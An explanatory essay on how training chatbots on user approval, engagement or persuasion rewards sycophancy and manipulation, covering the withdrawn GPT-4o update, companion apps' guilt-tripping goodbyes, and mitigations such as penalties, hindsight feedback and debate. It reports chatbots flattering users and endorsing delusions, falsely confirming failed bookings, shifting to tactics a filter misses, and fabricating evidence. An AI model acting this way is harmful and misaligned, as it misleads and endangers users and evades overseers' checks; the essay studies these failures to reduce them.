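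OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, and users soon complained that ChatGPT was absurdly flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that when one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the chatbot's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

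In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer explanation of May 2 lists several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

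This can happen even if none of the signals changes. Suppose flattering replies lose one point on the primary signal but gain two on user ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, flattery loses 0.4 points overall and becomes less common. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.2 points and becomes more common. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not give the real weights.

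OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of several candidate versions, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return each day. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had liked it.

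The sources differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

### What the update establishes about cause

OpenAI would have to train the same update without the new rating signal to find out what the signal contributed, and it doesn't report such a comparison in either of its accounts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's internal investigators attributed the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked, but don't describe how the investigators reached this conclusion. User ratings were also not new to ChatGPT, since OpenAI described them in April as a normal part of how it teaches its models,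 so the problem may have come from the form or strength of the new signal, or from its combination with the other changes.

There is better evidence that user approval also helped decide which version OpenAI released. Engineers built many candidates, tested a handful on users and chose the most popular. This resembles best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of replies. Even if HH had become sycophantic because of its memory or its data, the A/B test would still have favored it, provided users liked the flattery. OpenAI's own account supports this role for user approval, since the company said that the positive reactions outweighed the testers' doubts.

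Many vocal users hated the version that test users had liked. People who complain in public may not be typical, or compliments may please users at first but annoy them when repeated. Either way, blatant flattery was a risky way to keep users' approval.

Milder sycophancy remained after the rollback. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not restore an older version because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. Hackenburg and colleagues also found a March 2025 version of GPT-4o more persuasive and less accurate than an earlier one. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default.

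### What affirmation earns from users

An A/B test of a whole update cannot show which of its features users liked. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied affirmation directly. They first measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta affirm what users have done or plan to do. The prompts were 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole" in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

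The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to mean percentage points, because it matches the average of the three results. On requests for advice, people affirmed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models sided with 51% of the Reddit posters and affirmed 47% of the harmful actions.

These figures depend on how the researchers counted. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, describes the methods. For the Reddit posts, each model had to say only whether the poster was at fault. Because readers had blamed every poster in the sample, a model that guessed at random would have sided with half of them. Distinguishing a bias toward the user from poor judgment also requires posts by people who were blameless,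 as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. For the other prompts, the rate covers only replies that explicitly took a side, typically about 900 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice. When the researchers counted the remaining replies in other ways, the models still affirmed users much more than people did, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with participants who were criticized, those who were affirmed rated themselves 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.5 to 1.5 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.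 When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of the affirmed group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the criticized group.

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more and said they were more likely to use it again, by about 13%. Telling them that a person had written the reply increased their trust in it but did not change how much it affected their judgment.

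These experiments with real people support the most basic of the three claims about optimizing for influence, that the problematic replies score higher. But they do not show that training on approval made the models sycophantic, because the affirmation in the live conversations came from instructions. The researchers told copies of GPT-4o to treat the user's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

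The comparison of 11 models cannot settle the question either, because it compares the models with people, not with their own earlier versions. A model could have learned to affirm users from supportive advice in its original training text or from example answers that developers wrote. Cheng and colleagues say that optimizing for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing. The theory makes this plausible, but they did not test it. The GPT-4o version they tested dates from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so that update cannot explain its behavior.

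The experiments may also overstate how much people prefer sycophancy. The critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as morally unacceptable whatever the facts, and nobody checked who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have been right, or may have disliked being condemned. The experiments included no balanced reply for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as implicit support. A chatbot that acknowledged the user's feelings and then explained the other person's side might have earned ratings closer to those of the affirming one.

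### Rewarding longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that optimized directly for engagement. The researchers worked with Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The underlying model had 6 billion parameters and was trained further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

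Their reward model learned from records of users' behavior, so nobody had to rate replies by hand. One version predicted whether the user would keep chatting, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third combined the two. The system then generated four candidate replies and chose the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling with N = 4). The table gives the changes in a 30-day test on new users, relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

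| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, average conversation length rose by up to 70%. Drawing 16 candidate responses instead of four lengthened conversations further, as one would expect from stronger optimization.

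Of the three rewards, the one that prolonged conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back. A company that rewards long conversations may therefore get replies that make it hard to stop chatting but that users don't especially value. Irvine and colleagues did not analyze the content of the selected replies, so their results don't show whether selection favored flattery, cliffhangers or just better writing.

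### Guilt and hooks at goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what companion apps do when users try to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and read the chatbots' replies to the goodbyes.

PolyBuzz used at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none.

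De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect on people by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot responded with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modeled on the apps, and participants could then leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows these results alongside how common each tactic was among the apps' manipulative replies.

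| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages sent afterward | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hinting at something more ("before you go...") | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint (grabbing the user's arm) | 13.4% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving early | 34.2% | 0.98 | 48 |
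| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they were enjoying it. The hints made people curious enough to stay, and some people wrote back to object because they were angry. In a sample of participants who continued, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many apparently stayed just to be polite.

If a company rewarded messages sent after a goodbye, training would favor hints most strongly. Training on whether users later quit would probably discourage restraint and neediness, but not hints, which did not make people more inclined to leave the app. That may change if someone hears "before you go" every evening and tires of it. The experiment measured only people's stated intentions after one imagined exchange.

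### Learned, designed or prompted

De Freitas and colleagues suspect that commercial incentives explain the apps' behavior, because most of the apps earn more when users stay longer. But outsiders cannot tell from the replies whether training on engagement produced them. A developer may have instructed the chatbot to discourage users from leaving. On several of the apps, users also create the characters, and a character described as a jealous partner will tend to act like one. A chatbot trained on fiction may describe grabbing someone's arm because characters in novels do that. Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose, persona and business model, so comparing it with them does not isolate the effect of the incentive.

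Two results count against engagement training as the main cause. The apps' most common tactic, complaining that the user is leaving early, was among the least effective at prolonging conversations, while hints were less than half as common. And Chai, whose engagement rewards Irvine and colleagues had described in 2023, had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that used it. Neither result is conclusive, because Chai may have changed its system by 2025, and such complaints may work better on someone who has talked to the same character for months than on a stranger in an experiment.

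There is stronger evidence that GPT-4o learned its tactic in training, because its flattery increased after an update that included a new approval signal. Similar evidence for a companion app would require giving a model the same character and instructions before and after engagement training, then comparing its goodbyes. A company could easily run this test, but outsiders usually can't.

### What companies say about using feedback

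Companies have publicly confirmed that they train major chatbots on user feedback, such as hearts at Meta and thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI, but they rarely say how much weight it gets. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Staff called this "local user preference optimization."

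Early versions that relied heavily on these signals did not do noticeably better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Their popularity must have come from something else, which may have been flattery or clearer or friendlier writing. Some employees warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular with users.

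Commercial pressure to use feedback continued after the failed update. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. In December, Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals" and to aim for the top of LM Arena, which ranks models by users' choices between two answers, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Tangermann interprets this as a decision to pursue engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. The quoted phrase could also mean something milder, since a company could make better use of ratings by correcting for users' taste for flattery.

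OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite protests from users who found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day. OpenAI said it had taken users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It could have done that by writing new instructions or offering a choice of personalities, so it is unclear from the statement whether users' ratings served as a reward in training.

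### Evidence about vulnerable users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. In some conversations the reporters describe, the chatbot endorsed delusions, telling one person that he was living in a simulation and another that she could talk to spirits. As of November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, whose claims about what caused the deaths are allegations. After one family sued in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

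OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because many of these people would have been unwell without it. They also come from after GPT-5's release, so they are weak evidence of GPT-4o's effect.

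Researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 chatbot users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but the study doesn't establish whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used the chatbot more.

The individual cases show more directly how validation can go wrong, but they do not establish that approval training caused the harm. They also extend well beyond the few days when the withdrawn update was live. Many occurred in the spring and summer of 2025, when the restored version, which was also sycophantic, was widely available. A chatbot that is slightly too agreeable with everyone could seriously harm someone developing a delusion, even if it does little harm to most users.

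In simulations by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to treat gullible users worse than others, but the reported cases don't show that ChatGPT singled anyone out. To test for that, researchers could send the same request from accounts with different stored histories, some of which suggest that the user is dependent or easily convinced. OpenAI says it has seen cases in which stored information about a user made the effects of sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase.

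## Attempts to train for approval or persuasion without manipulation

Companies have good reasons to keep learning from people's reactions, since ratings and sales also reflect how clear, useful and pleasant to read a model's replies are. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep these rewards while preventing the manipulation they can produce. Some have changed the examples a model learns from or the behavior it starts with. Others have changed the reward, or who gives the feedback and when.

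### Adding safe examples and filtering out harmful ones

Williams and colleagues first added safety data to every round of their training on simulated users' ratings. The data came from two public collections of human preferences, and the chatbot learned from preferred replies as if users had given them a thumbs-up and from rejected ones as if users had given them a thumbs-down. Harmful behavior fell only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. The chatbot did score better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a company that relied on those tests might conclude that the safety data had worked. A plausible explanation is that a model can fit both sets of examples at once, by answering ordinary safety questions carefully while still encouraging the users who reward encouragement.

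Next, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. In the simplest version, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the chatbot's behavior was harmful, and another version gave it a list of principles as well. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed any conversation that scored above 2. The last version used the harmful replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the harm score and the negative examples were not additive.

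With GPT-4o-mini as a filter, the booking chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter could see the booking tool's errors, and its instructions explained that users could not see them and gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The new tactic may be harder to detect than the original lie, since travelers eventually discover that they have no ticket but may never learn that the tool failed if they have dropped their plans.

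The filter left the incentive in place because users still disliked honest reports of errors. Suppose 160 conversations consist of 16 false confirmations rated 9, eight attempts to talk the user out of booking rated 7, and 136 honest error reports rated 3, and the ten best-rated conversations serve as good examples. Without a filter, all ten contain false confirmations. If a filter removes every false confirmation, the top ten are the eight attempts to talk the user out of booking and two honest reports. Those attempts then make up 80% of the good examples, although they were only 5% of the original conversations. To prevent this, a filter would have to catch every tactic that pleases users more than honesty does.

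In the therapy and politics settings, the conversations that passed the filter were much milder than the chatbot's typical output, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful replies. It apparently generalized from borderline examples, so training on mild encouragement also made stronger encouragement more common. Filtering may therefore fail even when each remaining example looks acceptable by itself.

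### Instructions, demonstrations and fabrication detection

Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutor models instructions that described every strategy in the study's catalogue, prohibited the misaligned ones and told the models to argue only from the evidence provided. Before any persuasion training, these instructions reduced the number of distinct misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the smaller Qwen model and 14% for the larger one.

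They also fine-tuned some of the models on demonstrations from games in which the LLM judge had found no misaligned strategy. With 614 demonstrations written by the model itself, the reduction grew to 19% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger. Demonstrations from the stronger GPT-5.4-mini gave reductions of 45% and 16%, respectively.

Most of this improvement faded within 100 updates once the models were trained for belief shift alone. They returned to misaligned strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations remained somewhat better than those that had not. The theory of reweighting suggests that this happens because demonstrations make a tactic rarer without changing how well it scores. If demonstrations cut fabrication from 10% to 1% of replies, and fabrications score one point higher than honest replies, two to three rounds of training at β = 1 would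 restore the original 10%.

The models could break the rules even after acknowledging them. In one game, the model playing the prosecutor listed in its reasoning the permitted strategies it would use and said it would avoid the prohibited ones. In its argument, it then dated a letter to November 1, 1849, and claimed that the letter matched the original estate records. Neither detail was in the evidence.

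Wei and colleagues tested whether the prosecutors were unable to tell which of their claims were unsupported by training them to recognize fabrications while also training them to persuade. The examples included fabricated claims, genuine evidence, paraphrased evidence, and evidence with one detail changed, so that the model could not rely on length or style alone. Recognition became almost perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies per game barely changed. The reward for persuasion was the same as before, so a model that recognized a fabrication still had as much to gain from using it. However, the strategy count includes fabrication only once per game, so a fall from six fabricated claims to two might not change it.

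### Penalizing misaligned strategies

The prosecutors changed more when misaligned strategies cost them reward. Wei and colleagues used the formula

reward = belief shift + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies

The first two terms are the original reward. The LLM judge labels which misaligned strategies appear in the game. A prosecutor who both fabricates evidence and coerces the juror loses 0.6 points. The stubborn juror starts at 0.1, so the belief shift cannot exceed 0.9. Adding fabrication to an otherwise clean argument is now worthwhile only if it shifts the juror's belief by more than an additional 0.3.

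All the models in the table received the list of permitted and prohibited strategies. The figures show the changes after 200 updates with the penalty.

| Model | Demonstrations | Misaligned strategies | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (4 billion parameters) | None | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Larger (8 billion parameters) | None | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Smaller | From GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% | +31.0% |
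| Larger | From GPT-5.4-mini | −60.5% | +48.5% |

With the penalty, the models still became more persuasive, but much less so than without it, when the belief shift rose by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. Demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini improved both persuasion and alignment, while the models' own demonstrations offered little lasting advantage. This suggests that the models had trouble finding effective honest arguments on their own, and that learning from a stronger model reduced how much persuasiveness they lost by being honest. With the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations, the two small models balanced persuasion and alignment about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

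In the case of the sailor's stolen clothes, the prosecutor trained without a penalty invented a handwritten note and a surveillance video. A prosecutor trained with the penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations instead emphasized that a constable had found the clothes under a bed, and that the defendants had denied there was another room. The real evidence was enough to persuade even a stubborn juror, whose belief in the defendants' guilt rose from 0.10 to 0.35 after the first argument and to 0.82 after the second.

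The penalty reduced coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe, more than distortive ones, such as fabrication and misrepresentation. Some of the coercive language is open pressure that arguably isn't manipulative, so the totals in the table may overstate the reduction in manipulation. A model can avoid coercion by changing its wording, but to avoid fabrication it has to check each claim against the evidence, and penalty training did not noticeably improve its ability to do this. The formula may also have contributed to the difference. It penalizes each type of strategy only once, so fabricated claims after the first add nothing to the penalty.

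The judge that set the penalties also measured the results, so some of the improvement could come from prosecutors learning to avoid detection. The doctoral students' review is some evidence against this, since it included games from models trained with the penalty, and the students agreed with 91% of the judge's verdicts on the six most common misaligned strategies. The penalty also reduced misaligned strategies when the models sold houses or gave nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

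### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Wei and colleagues set their penalty at 0.3 for every game. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the model's original agreeing replies, and m₀ the average over its original correcting replies. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing reply reduces this factor to exp(−βλ) × m₁/m₀. Agreement stays at its original level when the factor equals 1, which requires

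λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training doesn't increase agreement and no penalty is needed.

The penalty lowers the weight of all agreeing replies by the same factor, so the better-written ones keep their advantage over other agreeing replies. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the original, the penalized model is the closest in KL divergence to the one unpenalized training would produce. The guarantee only rules out an increase in agreement, so a model that endorsed false beliefs 10% of the time before training may still do so afterward.

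If every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correction, the required penalty is one point at any β. When scores vary, the required penalty can depend heavily on the optimization pressure, β. Suppose corrections always score 1, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and 1% score 10. At β = 0.3, no penalty is needed. At β = 1, the required penalty is 4.4 points, even though agreeing replies score lower on average. A developer who raises β would therefore have to recalculate the penalty.

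Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that prevents an increase on average, because calculating a separate one for every prompt would take too much computation. Both versions apply only when the user is wrong, since penalizing all agreement would also teach the model to contradict users who are right. A developer therefore has to detect the user's mistake as well as the model's agreement.

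If the detector is unreliable, a penalty can lower the detected rate of agreement while the true rate rises. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies agree with a false belief, that these replies score one point higher than corrections, and that the detector misses a fifth of them. With β = 3 and a one-point penalty, the detected replies lose their advantage but the missed ones keep it. The true rate of agreement rises from 10% to 35%, while the detected rate falls from 8% to 6%. Even an unlimited penalty would leave the true rate at 31%. The filtered booking chatbot similarly moved from a tactic the judge could recognize to one it often missed.

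Shapira and colleagues describe such errors as the main practical difficulty, since users often only hint at their beliefs and a neutral reply can resemble a soft endorsement. They did not test their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It is still untested whether the smallest penalty would preserve more of the benefits of preference training than cruder ones.

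### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A judge that looks for specific tactics can miss a false impression that builds up over several messages. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead measures belief misalignment, which is how far a conversation moves a listener's beliefs away from the truth. Suppose a house has no garage and the buyer at first thinks there is a 50% chance it has one. If the seller's remarks raise this to 90%, the buyer's belief has moved 0.4 further from the truth. If the seller admits there is no garage and the buyer's estimate falls to 10%, it has moved 0.4 closer. The measure adds up these changes over all relevant facts and divides by the number of messages the seller sent.

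The measure depends on the listener's final beliefs, so it can also detect deception by omission or with true statements. Its correlation with people's ratings of deceptiveness in 60 conversations was 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to persuade simulated buyers to view a house. Some versions learned by imitating example conversations, and others by reinforcement learning with KTO or PPO, another common method. The table shows how well the sellers did at their task and how much they misled buyers, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

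| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Imitation of examples | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered examples | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for task success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for success and accurate beliefs | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for accurate beliefs | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The best-known result is that the PPO seller was 77.6% less deceptive than Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had a misalignment score of 0.49. The PPO seller was 74% less deceptive than the model that the training started from.

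Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in task performance, but the average task reward fell by about a quarter. The drop may have come from the training itself rather than from honesty, because the seller trained with KTO and rewarded only for success also fell to 0.40. Imitating filtered examples reduced misalignment by 40% with no loss of task reward. Filtering worked better here than it did for Williams and colleagues, perhaps because nothing in this training rewarded pleasing the buyer.

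The seller with the lowest misalignment was not rewarded for selling. This result shows that reinforcement learning can make a seller more honest, but not whether it would work as well if the seller were also being trained to sell. The KTO seller with the combined reward is closer to that case, and it improved less.

Telling models to be truthful had mixed effects. It lowered belief misalignment from 0.48 to 0.33 for a Gemma model but raised it from 0.67 to 0.75 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

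The house has only five relevant features, and the researchers know the truth about each one. A developer could create similar training tasks for products with known specifications. The measure is much harder to apply when a user asks who was at fault in an argument, because the chatbot gets only one side's account and there may be no agreed answer.

### Feedback after the consequences

Developers can also ask for feedback later, after the user has found out whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise customers in an online store. The chatbot sees the specifications of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. In one example, the customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of them did.

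In ordinary training, the simulated customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation. The rating depends on what the customer expects, so a chatbot can raise it by creating false hopes. In a method Liang and colleagues call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the customer first decides whether to buy. Another model then simulates the outcome, for example by revealing that the television lacks 8K resolution, and the customer rates the chatbot after learning the outcome.

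The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate, provided they don't depend on what the chatbot said. If the simulator wrongly gives a television 8K resolution, it will make the same mistake whether or not the chatbot describes the television honestly. The chatbot therefore cannot improve its rating by deceiving the customer about the product. It could do so if the simulator treated the chatbot's claims as true.

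When the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers became more satisfied while their purchases got worse. When the chatbots trained on ratings given with hindsight, both satisfaction and the quality of purchases rose. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the two kinds of chatbot with pre-written replies. Participants asked about products and decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product met their requirements.

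| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The more honest chatbot scored only 0.05 points lower on immediate satisfaction, which is encouraging for a company that worries about losing customers' approval. The small gap also suggests that these people's ratings would have given the dishonest chatbot little advantage, even without hindsight. That chatbot learned to be dishonest from the ratings of simulated customers, who may have been easier to impress.

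Late feedback can still reward bad advice if the early consequences are pleasant, as they were for the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' risky-advice setting. A real patient who skips a dose of transplant medication may also feel fine the next day. The method therefore works best for choices whose results become clear soon, such as whether a product has the promised features. It helps less with political persuasion or flattery about a poem, where the user may never see an outcome that corrects the false impression.

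### Adding an opponent

Debate gives the listener a second source of arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. In each debate, two copies of a model defended different answers over three rounds. In the comparison condition, a single adviser defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

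Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after debates, 78% of the time with a single adviser, and 60% of the time with no help. Language model judges chose correctly 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive with best-of-N sampling, in which a model generated up to 16 arguments and another model picked the most convincing. In debates, this made language-model judges more accurate, because the models became better at defending right answers than wrong ones. But it made judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, with no opponent to object.

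All the models could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The judges were told to trust only verified quotations, whereas the juror in the Old Bailey game had to accept everything as true. But verification alone does not explain the benefit of debate, because the single adviser's quotations were checked in the same way and it still misled judges more as it became more persuasive. A dishonest adviser can choose real quotations that support the wrong answer and leave out the rest, but an opponent can supply the missing passages.

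In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, rather than only selecting arguments. Language-model judges became more accurate with the trained debaters, and the researchers found signs that training had made the arguments stronger and more informative. They found no such improvement with models trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

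Debate has not always helped. Khan and colleagues cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions, and a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues that found no benefit when the debaters were language models. The quality of the debaters may explain part of the difference. When human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater defending the right answer had argued badly, often by picking weak quotations.

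Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders. They suggest that this advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. Their chatbots had no opponent, so the finding is consistent with the results for a single adviser and doesn't contradict the results for debate.

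Khan and colleagues expect debate to need verifiable evidence, because without it a debater could invent a version of the story that supports its answer without the judge knowing. Their judges had less information than the debaters but were not less capable, so it is uncertain whether people could judge debaters that reason much better than they do.

Debate also changes what the developer is optimizing. It helps a judge reach the right answer, while a company with a mediocre product wants customers to buy it anyway and has no reason to show them a competitor's reply. A developer could still train the seller against an opponent and deploy only the seller. Researchers could test this directly by adding a defense lawyer to the Old Bailey game. The lawyer would have access to the evidence list and could tell the juror that the surveillance video does not exist.
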